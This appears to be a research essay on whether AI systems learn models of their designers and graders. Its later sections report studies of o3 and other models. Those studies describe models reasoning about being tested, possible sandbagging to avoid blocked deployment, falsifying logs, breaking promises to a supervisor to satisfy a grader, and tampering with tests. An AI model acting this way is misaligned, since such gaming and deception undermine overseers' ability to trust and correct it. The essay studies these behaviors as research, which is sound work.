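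We can exclude perverse designers by assuming that people usually try to get what they want. This does not exclude designers who make milder errors, such as thinking puzzles are easier than they are. If we prefer the simplest explanation of the rewards, we will probably infer a competent designer, because that explanation does not have to include a mistake. If the designer did make the mistake, however, we will infer the wrong goal.

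Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would make it possible to infer people's goals.

### What further assumptions make possible

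Later results show how much depends on such assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey research in economics and machine learning that infers goals from choices. By their count, observing someone choose among three actions in each of ten situations reveals 20 numbers, but describing the person's rewards, beliefs and patience takes 321.

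If we know what a person wants, we can sometimes infer what the person believes. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, the direction of the serves then reveals how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. Similarly, if we knew that a designer wanted to test learners, we could infer from the puzzles how skilled the designer thinks the learners are.

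Inferring goals from known beliefs is harder. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if we know how a person plans, their behavior in one environment leaves part of the reward undetermined. Suppose we pay someone for entering a park and charge them the same amount for leaving, and they don't discount later payments. The two payments cancel out on any walk that starts and ends outside the park, so the person's choice among such walks can't reveal whether the payments exist. But the payments may affect the person's behavior if the environment changes, for example if the park's exit closes.

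Observing the same person in a second environment can resolve ambiguity about their reward. According to Rawat and Rust, the person's behavior in two environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each and the person plans as assumed. They also report that some predictions about new situations are possible even when the reward is unknown.

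Such methods can work even when people plan imperfectly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each of several people falls short of the best behavior, then discard every reward under which someone would exceed that limit. Each additional person can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. With enough variety in what people do, the method can recover the rewards that make the best behavior optimal, even if nobody comes close to it. But the limits have to come from outside the data, and a limit of 1 on the paper's scale would exclude no rewards.

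Another approach is to specify which kinds of mistakes are possible and estimate them along with the goals. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this for language models playing three games that pit a player's own payoff against the good of the group or the environment. The mistakes they allowed for included limited foresight, repetition of earlier moves and random lapses. Their method predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and what it learned from one game helped to predict choices in the others. This is good evidence that the estimated goals and mistakes were useful in combination, but weaker evidence that the goals were correct, since the method could still count other kinds of mistakes as preferences.

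Even if we know an agent's goal and it plans perfectly, we can't always predict its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each turns out for ordinary patients. They ask which it would choose if another drug fixed the patients' blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit all the data equally well, but under this change one gives the treatments success rates of 20% and 80%, and the other gives 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict its choice. In other cases the data do rule out some choices, and the paper gives an exact condition for when this is possible. For the same reason, we might know a designer's goal and still not know which tasks the designer would set in new circumstances.

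Evidence besides behavior can help reveal a designer's purposes. An agent may help another out of altruism, to gain a favor in return or to build an alliance, and *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) points out that these motives are indistinguishable without access to the agent's reasoning. A designer's notes could provide that access, but they would not settle everything, because people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

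### Predicting a designer without knowing the purpose

A learner that compares its tasks with the pool may be able to infer that somebody chose them, even without knowing why. Both designers in the table would leave the same evidence that they prefer medium puzzles for novices.

Predicting the designer's choices requires more, but a system can still do it with the wrong goal if it is also wrong about the designer's mistakes in a way that compensates. A system that assumes the encouraging designer wants to test learners would correctly predict hard puzzles for experts. It could pass tests for a designer model that change the learners or the available puzzles and still be wrong about what the designer wants.

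The error would become apparent if the system had to choose the puzzles itself. It would give the novices medium-difficulty puzzles, although the designer would have been happier with easy ones. To do better, the system would have to know which part of the designer's behavior was a mistake, and it can't work that out from the choices without further assumptions. It might also attribute the goal to the wrong person, as language models sometimes do when they confuse one authority's wishes with another's.

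To notice that a reward leaves out something the designer cares about, which is the main benefit of a designer model discussed in this section, a system must separate the designer's goals from their mistakes. The danger that Kumar and Garrabrant describe doesn't require this separation, because a system that can predict what its auditors will check and approve can produce answers that suit them, whether it attributes their approval to their goals or to their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore limits how well a system can serve its designers more than how well it can predict their behavior.

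## What a designer model costs, and when training favors it

Predicting designers' choices takes more computation than using a table of task frequencies, even if the system does not separate the designers' goals from their errors. Whether training produces a designer model depends on how much the model improves predictions relative to the extra computation it needs.

### The cost of inferring a goal

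A table can predict how likely a task is with one lookup. A designer model has to account for each goal the designer might have and what the designer would choose given that goal. If the designer may or may not care about each of ten task features, there are 1,024 possible goals. With a pool of 1,000 tasks, the noisy-chooser formula then needs about a million values, one for each task under each goal. If the designer might also hold any of 20 beliefs about the learner's skill, it needs about 20 million. Each value can take a lot of computation, because it depends on how well the designer expects the learner to do on that task.

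Researchers call this approach *inverse planning* because it infers a goal by simulating the plans that would lead to it. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) give the computation needed for exact inference as G × B × T, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the amount of planning per step and T is the number of steps observed. In their experiment, people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which word it was spelling. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. With 800 words, 100 units of planning per step and ten steps, exact inference takes 800,000 units. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) analyze the problem in terms of NP-hardness and restrictions that can make NP-hard problems manageable. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard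 as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

One such shortcut is to check only a few plausible goals. If the agent puts *i* on top of *nk*, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may propose "pink". If the agent then puts *t* on top of *p*, the method drops "pink", because that move would be a poor way to spell it. The method was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. But its proposals come from statistics about which letters occur together in words, so it relies on familiarity with the goals people tend to have. A network trained on the choices of many designers could acquire similar shortcuts, while one trained on only one designer's choices has much less to learn them from.

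### Why training may have no use for a designer model

Suppose a designer sets the task probabilities once, a program draws each task independently, and a network has learned the probabilities exactly. Its expected log loss on the next task is then as low as possible. A perfect designer model would give the same probabilities and therefore the same loss. Modeling the designer doesn't help within a task either, because Bayes' rule needs only each task's prior probability, not the reason for it. Log loss therefore doesn't favor a designer model, and a penalty on large weights would probably discourage the extra weights that a designer model needs.

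This argument is sound, but it describes the end of training in an unusually simple setting. It applies only if the system has seen enough tasks to learn their probabilities, those probabilities don't change, and the system's outputs don't affect which tasks come later. It also doesn't rule out a designer model that formed early in training, while the probabilities were still uncertain, and remained because removing it would not lower the loss.

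### Counting bits when tasks are limited

With a limited number of tasks, a model that has fewer numbers to estimate makes better predictions. If a model estimates k numbers from n tasks, its expected loss on the next task exceeds the minimum by about 0.72 × k/n bits. For a table of 1,000 task types, the excess is 0.07 bits after 10,000 tasks and 0.0007 bits after a million. Adding up these losses over all n tasks gives a standard rule for the cost of fitting a model:

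cost = (k/2) × log₂ n bits

This is also roughly the length of a message that states the k numbers as precisely as the data justify, so researchers call it a *description length*. For 100,000 tasks, the table takes 500 × 16.6, or about 8,300 bits. A designer model with five adjustable numbers takes about 42 bits, plus the length of the program that turns those numbers into task probabilities. If both fit the tasks equally well, the designer model has the shorter description as long as its program is under about 8,260 bits, or roughly one kilobyte.

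The program can be that short only if it calculates a task's value from features of the task, such as its difficulty and its resemblance to earlier tasks. If the program has to list a value for each of the 1,000 types, the designer model needs as many numbers as the table.

Real designers also have habits that no simple goal explains, so a designer model will usually fit somewhat worse than a table. Even a small difference matters over 100,000 tasks:

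| How well the designer model fits | Longest program with which it still beats the table |
|---|---|
| As well as the table | 8,260 bits |
| 0.01 bits worse per task | 7,260 bits |
| 0.05 bits worse per task | 3,260 bits |
| 0.1 bits worse per task | None |

More data makes this problem worse. With a million tasks, the table takes about 10,000 bits, and a misfit of 0.01 bits per task adds about as many to the designer model. The table then gives the shorter total description, however short the designer program is.

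A mechanical rule with five adjustable numbers would beat the table in the same way. It might, for example, make tasks less common the further their length is from a typical length. Compression favors structure, whether or not the structure comes from a purpose. If the rule's program is shorter than the designer's and fits equally well, the rule gives the better description.

A designer model can do better than mechanical rules when it covers many circumstances. Suppose the 100,000 tasks come from 20 different circumstances, such as different learners and budgets, and each requires its own five-number rule. Fitting the rules takes about 610 bits, compared with 42 for a single designer whose goal stays the same. The designer program can therefore be about 570 bits longer than the program for the rules before it loses its advantage, but 570 bits is only about 70 characters of text. With 1,000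 circumstances, it can be about 16,600 bits longer. If a system already models people for other reasons, only the instructions for applying that model to the designer add to the length.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that the penalty for complexity is smaller in wider networks, so description length is an imperfect guide to what a network learns. A larger network can more easily hold either a designer model or the table, so we can't predict from size alone which it will learn.

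### When the tasks change or respond

Now suppose the designer adopts a new goal every 10,000 tasks. A table that starts over with each goal takes about 66,000 bits over 100,000 tasks. The designer model refits only its five numbers, which takes about 330 bits in total, and it needs its program only once. It therefore takes fewer bits than the table if its program is shorter than about 66,000 bits. This advantage is smaller if the same few goals keep returning, because a system can store a table for each.

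*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) supports part of this argument. It compares models of a cause and its effect and finds that the model with the correct causal direction adapts faster by a large factor after a change to the cause. If a designer's goal causes the choice of tasks, a system that models the choice this way has to revise only its beliefs about the goal when the goal changes.

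A learner may also need to predict how the designer will respond to its outputs. Suppose the designer makes the puzzles harder after each success. Knowing this doesn't help the learner if training scores each answer separately, but if training rewards its total score over a month, the learner might do better by failing now and then.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents with long-term goals need this sort of knowledge. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n steps, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then reveal the probability P of each transition in its environment to within

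√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the puzzle example, we could let the learner choose between two goals. In one, a hard puzzle follows at most k of its next successes, and in the other, a hard puzzle follows more than k. A capable learner pursues whichever is more likely, so we can estimate how often success leads to a hard puzzle by varying k and seeing where the choice changes. If the true probability is 0.5 and the learner is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, we can estimate the probability from its choices to within 0.1. The estimate can be useful even when the learner is less reliable. In an environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the transitions with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

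They also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with the immediate result need not contain any information about transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The learner in this example must know how the tasks respond to its outputs, but for that it only needs to know that they get harder after it succeeds, not what the designer wants.

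### Tracking the hidden state of a process

Networks trained only to predict what comes next often learn about the hidden causes of their data. For example, one simple process prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its *hidden state* is the position in this cycle. Someone who sees two 1s in a row can work out that the second was the random digit, so the next digit must be 0. An observer's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states, given the data so far.

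In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of such processes. One process had three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the correct belief states and recovered the fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so the map alone had not produced it.

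Networks can also keep information that makes no difference to the next prediction. In another process, two random digits are followed by a third that shows whether they differ. Many belief states lead to the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) much better than the distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). This seems to conflict with the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose Othello networks tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. The difference may be partly because Shai and colleagues used much smaller problems.

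Suppose a designer alternates between periods of testing the learner and periods of encouraging it, and a network trains on the resulting series of puzzles. The designer's current aim is part of the hidden state of the process, so the network will probably come to track it. The network might even distinguish two aims that lead to the same next puzzle, if they lead to different ones later. But if it represents the aims only as two unlabeled states, it can detect when the designer has switched without representing what the designer is trying to achieve.

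The designer and the learner can also influence each other, with the designer responding to the learner's answers and the learner responding to the designer's tasks. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on records of such interactions and found that the networks represent each participant in a separate part of their internal activity. A joint representation of five participants could need up to 59,048 dimensions, while separate representations need 40 in total. The networks' activity closely matched the separate representations. When the researchers replaced a network's representation of one participant, its predictions changed almost exactly as they should.

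*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that networks favor such separate representations even when they have enough capacity for the joint one. A network might therefore represent its designer separately from the rest of its data even when limited capacity doesn't force it to.

However, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as the interaction of two participants, so being able to describe a process this way doesn't show that either participant exists. Their participants are simple automata, which have memory but no goals. Hiding one participant's outputs can also mix the beliefs together. In one experiment, the exact belief state needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8 when either participant's outputs were hidden. A learner that sees its tasks but not what the designer wrote or measured in between may face the same difficulty.

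Large language models can track hidden states in processes that are new to them, using only the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, most of them designed for the study. A linear map recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, which suggests that the models use it. The predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, so a short record of tasks might not be enough for this kind of tracking.

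The evidence from ordinary text is more limited. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered a teacher model among eight hidden states while it wrote documents, then trained a student model on those documents. The student tracked the hidden state without access to the teacher, though less precisely than an ideal observer. The hidden state resembles a designer's aim in that it affects the text a system learns from. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on natural data, without knowing which hidden states to expect. Of 13 promising groups of features, only a few passed tests meant to separate real belief states from accidental patterns, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

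Tracking hidden states is also not enough to predict what would happen if circumstances changed. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model of an agent, which takes the agent's observations as inputs, from a joint model of the agent and its environment. The joint model is the smallest that predicts the process as it actually unfolds. A network that tracks a designer's moods perfectly may have learned only this joint model. To predict how the designer would treat a kind of learner absent from training, it would also need to know how the designer responds to different observations.

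### What adapting to changes requires

A *causal model* describes which variables influence which others, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone changes one of them. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned such a model if it can adapt to enough changes. The agent knows which change has occurred, makes a decision and receives a score. A change is *local* if it alters a variable's value without depending on any other variable. If the agent decides optimally after every local change and every random mixture of local changes, its decisions reveal the causal links and probabilities of everything that influences the score. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they reveal an approximate model.

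To see how decisions can reveal causes, suppose a learner earns a point for guessing whether the next puzzle will be medium or hard. The designer currently believes that the learner is a novice. We don't know that this designer gives novices a hard puzzle 20% of the time and experts 70%, but we can work it out from the learner's guesses:

1. We tell the learner that, with probability q, someone will replace the designer's puzzle with a hard one. The best guess changes from medium to hard when q reaches 0.375. At that point, the two puzzles are equally likely, so 0.375 + 0.625 × P(hard for a novice) = 0.5, and the unknown probability is 0.2.
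2. We tell the learner that, with probability p, the designer will instead believe that the learner is an expert. The best guess changes when p reaches 0.6. Then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × P(hard for an expert) = 0.5, and the unknown probability is 0.7.

A learner that always makes the best guess must therefore have information equivalent to both probabilities. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the general result by working backward from the score. To control its score despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the score's direct causes affect the score, then how other causes affect those direct causes, and so on.

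The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its score, and that at least one change in the environment alters the best decision. It holds for almost all environments, with exceptions that require finely tuned probabilities. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can handle fewer changes will still have learned part of the causal model.

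The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data can't reveal a causal link, the system can't learn it and will fail when a change makes the link matter. A network trained on a single designer with a fixed goal may make bad predictions when the goal changes.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a learner whose answers influence its later tasks. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new goals in the same environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments.

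A system might not be told when its designer changes. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to infer such changes from experience. If two situations look the same when an agent has to act but require different actions, an agent that does well in both must have stored something that tells them apart. It doesn't need to do this if the same actions are best in both. A system could therefore treat a designer who wants to test learners and one who wants to save on printing as the same until the difference affects its answers.

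Even a system that looks for changes may not be able to identify their cause. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Similarly, a designer who starts choosing more hard puzzles may have a new goal or a new belief about the learner. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose that an agent track the probabilities of different changes together with its beliefs about the current state.

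The system's causal model must include the designer only if the system has to adapt to changes in what causes the designer's choices, such as a new goal, a smaller budget or a report that the learner has improved. A second condition is that the system learns of the change, or of evidence for it, without being told how it affects the tasks. If someone announces that 60% of the puzzles will now be hard, the system can use this number without knowing anything about the designer.

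For training to favor a designer model, changes in the designer must also affect the best answer. A properly made Sudoku has one solution regardless of who set it or why, so a system that can solve every Sudoku gains nothing from knowing the designer's goal. In an ARC puzzle, several rules can fit the two or three examples given, and the designer's preferences may then help to choose between them. The theorem does not cover changes to the scoring, because it assumes a fixed scoring method.

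Even an accurate causal model of these influences might leave out the designer's purpose. Suppose hard puzzles stop improving learners' skills. In the theorem, a local change to the puzzles' effects doesn't change how the designer chooses them. But a designer who wants learners to improve would choose differently after hearing of the change. To predict that response, the system needs to model how the designer's beliefs about the puzzles' effects influence which ones the designer sets.

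## Evidence from language models that reason about their graders

In theory, training favors a model of the designer when the designer's situation changes in ways that affect the best answer. We can see what happens in practice by studying large language models, because developers train them on vast numbers of graded tasks and many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer.

Suppose a developer wants a model that fixes bugs and admits when it can't, but the grader only checks whether the code passes some tests. A trained model that passes most tests may only have learned habits that scored well. It may instead represent the grader and do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, or represent the developer's intention and act on that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, we can't tell from the model's behavior which of these it has learned.

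New information can distinguish these possibilities. After learning that the grader has started to reward short code, a model that follows the grader should write shorter code, while one that acts out of habit should not change. A model that follows the developer should also not change, unless it treats the grader's preferences as evidence of the developer's.

### Reasoning about scores during o3's training

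*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines o3, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. The post follows o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. The post uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

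Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at *alignment tests*, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and check whether it does. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% early in this stretch of training to 20.6% by the end, although o3 had not trained on tasks of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so o3 had not become suspicious of every test. Metagaming in the broader sense, as measured by an automatic monitor of o3's reasoning, increased on both kinds of test.

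Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In one alignment test, o3 has to record values that exceed a permitted limit and can avoid penalties by falsifying them. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

The increase also depended on the stated consequences of the score. In one test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common in this version over the course of training. It did not increase when the researchers changed the prompt so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The first version gives the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, so its choice depends more on what the evaluators are looking for.

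o3's reasoning often identified its scorer only vaguely. It referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in a single passage, and it came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for things outside the scenario. Across five alignment tests, it mentioned "Redwood", the name of a real AI safety group, more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to apply the name to almost anything connected with deception or testing. o3 seems to have modeled some scoring process without clearly separating the grader from the people behind it.

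Later safety training had uneven effects. Between the end of this stretch and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible programming task. In the test with the falsified log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The second result could mean that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

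### Why a simple test fails

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied two o3 *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They used tests in which what a grader rewards conflicts with what other people want. In one, the prompt might ask for an odd number while a block of metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones. Across these tests, the checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

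A better test would change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes. Putting the new information in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it, or recognize the test and act on what it thinks the testers want. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its siding with users is evidence that it follows the grader.

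Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model on made-up documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treat the new belief as established fact. The documents describe only what somebody prefers or rewards, and never show an AI system acting on that preference, because the model could then simply imitate what it had read.

The first version of the experiment used documents that described one authority at a time. To check it, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. If the test worked, documents about a grader's taste in code should have had the largest effect on the model trained to please graders. Instead, each model changed its code by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

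The models' reasoning showed why. After reading that European Union law requires lists to be built a certain way, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must want its code to comply with that law. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, where a model's belief about what one authority wants changes its beliefs about what another wants.

Suppose a model cares only about users and thinks they share the grader's taste nine times in ten. It always follows its best guess about what users want, so it will write loops if the documents describe a grader that prefers loops, and the alternative if they describe a grader that prefers the alternative. Its behavior changes completely, as it would if it cared only about the grader, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. Inferring users' taste from the grader's may even be sensible, since developers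 usually try to build graders that reward what users want.

### Giving two authorities opposite preferences

The solution was to describe a grader and a developer who disagree. One copy of the model reads that the grader wants one style and the developer wants the other, and a second copy reads the reverse. Between the two copies, a model that follows the grader should change in the opposite direction from one that follows the developer, and a model that acts out of habit should behave the same in both.

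The main experiments used three choices in Python code that have no correct answer:

- building a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension
- putting text in single or double quotes
- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping at once

The four authorities were a grader, the worldwide community of users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. The EU laws served as a comparison because a coding model has little reason to follow them. For each authority and preference, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents. In one, a fictional transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's leadership treats double quotes as a matter of core values. The researchers then trained each copy of the model on the documents about two authorities, roughly 20 million tokens (pieces of words) in total. The two sets were matched for length and number.

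The result is a *log-odds gap*:

gap = ln [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln [R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R₂ is how often it uses the same style when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other authority's. Using odds makes a real effect easier to see when the model almost always or almost never uses a style.

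Højmark and colleagues then repeated the check on the three models with known targets. On short Python problems, every model followed the preferences of the authority it had been trained to please. The model trained to please graders used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than in the reverse case. The model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model had favored the grader and training moved it toward users in every set. A small gap in favor of the grader is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Comparisons between models that read the same documents are more reliable, because any flaw in the documents affects both.

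### An honest model when the grader rewards honesty

The researchers tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but its growth was uncertain on some other tasks, such as a set of tool-use exercises.

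A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The model then received a programming task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool. To get the necessary access rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

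| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubles the odds that the early checkpoint breaks its promise and multiplies the odds for the late checkpoint by about 68. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both columns, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

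The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at nearly the same rate before it read any of the documents, and the documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it stop. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it had started, perhaps because they all draw attention to honesty.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership regards any lie as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it should make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. It does show that a system can represent what its developers want and still act on what it expects the grader to reward, so a model of the designer's purpose doesn't by itself give the system a reason to serve that purpose.

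### Other explanations for the o3 results

Late checkpoints might be better at recalling the documents. Among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, pooled across ten tasks, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled a preference correctly, and the grader's advantage still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks, so the comparison rests on few examples.

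The filter also leaves some room for belief transfer. An answer passes if the model correctly recalls what either authority wants and makes no mistake about the other. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader prefers single quotes but doesn't mention that the leadership wants double quotes. A model that had forgotten the disagreement might assume that the leadership shares the grader's preference. Every checkpoint could state the preferences accurately when the researchers asked directly, but it still might not recall them during a task.

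Other checks supported the original interpretation. The gap grew even among answers with reasoning of similar length. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but by similar amounts for all four authorities. A late checkpoint might still favor the grader partly because graders are more closely associated with code than company leaders are. The researchers have not yet tried an authority closer to programming than the grader, such as Python's official style guide.

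All of this comes from a single training run of one model. Two models trained by Redwood Research provide further evidence that training can cause the effect. Their training used programming tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests, a kind of cheating the documents never mentioned. On short Python problems, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 percentage points to 15. Training that rewards cheating can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, but the size of the increase differed greatly between these two models.

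### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

Critics of this research argue that much of the odd behavior of recent models is reflex. Many models have verbal tics that irritate users, perhaps because some grader once rewarded those tics. When a user complains, the model may agree and then repeat the tic in its next answer. If the model were pursuing the approval of the user, or of a grader that cares about the user's reaction, the complaint should have changed its behavior. The tic may have begun with somebody's theory of what users like, but the model can repeat it without having such a theory.

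The critics also argue that a model has different policies for different contexts, including one that it uses when a task looks like it will be scored. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Yet some people who use the model every day say they almost never see it cheat. A model that treated every request as a test to beat would be close to useless for open-ended work such as discussing a program's design, where there is no answer key to find.

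The researchers reply that other users see models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary programming. They also point to the experiment with opposite preferences, in which the late o3 checkpoint mostly stopped breaking promises once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A reflex would have continued after the reason for it disappeared. The critics accept this result, and the two positions are compatible. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency to follow the grader as varying with the kind of input, so a model may follow graders closely in programming tests and rely on habit or the user's wishes elsewhere.

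Kimi K2.5 may rely more on habit. It had learned to tamper with tests, but new beliefs about the grader had little effect on its coding style. According to Redwood, it had absorbed the training less thoroughly than gpt-oss-120b. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader, which Kimi may not have treated as its own.

The second objection concerns the idea of metagaming. Any capable language model has to work out where its input comes from, because the same words can mean different things from different people. Suppose two people send the model the same programming exercise. One just wants a working program, while the other is preparing for an exam and wants a solution that will also pass the examiner's hidden tests. Thinking about hidden tests is part of the second person's task but not the first's. The model can't tell from the prompt which person wrote it, so it can find out which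 thoughts belong to the scenario only by thinking about the author, and that already means stepping outside the scenario.

The researchers accept that the concept needs a better definition but think some cases are clear. In one, a prompt forbids the model from using code for its intermediate calculations. The model considers doing so anyway, reasons that someone could see it, and decides to obey. Nothing in the task mentions monitoring, and the model would lose this reason to obey if it thought nobody was looking. OpenAI also says metagaming is not harmful in itself. The misbehaving checkpoint never adopted the openly villainous character that other experiments have produced in language models.

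The objection makes it harder to treat the rate of metagaming as a measure of bad behavior, but it matters less for the question of what models represent. A model that reasons about who wrote an ambiguous prompt, and what the author would count as a good answer, is modeling the source of its task, whether or not that reasoning is bad behavior.

### Recognizing a test

cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that frontier models have become more aware of being tested as they have become more capable. But we can't tell how well a model distinguishes tests from real work only from how often it suspects a test. If it raised the possibility just as often in ordinary conversations, its suspicion would not be evidence that it was being tested.

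OpenAI found far lower rates of metagaming in real use than in its alignment tests, although the rates come from different models. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of the company's internal programming traffic and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

A model can also consider that a task may be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema, it found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Without that estimate, we know that the model's beliefs about its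 tester affect its choices, but not whether they make it behave better or worse.

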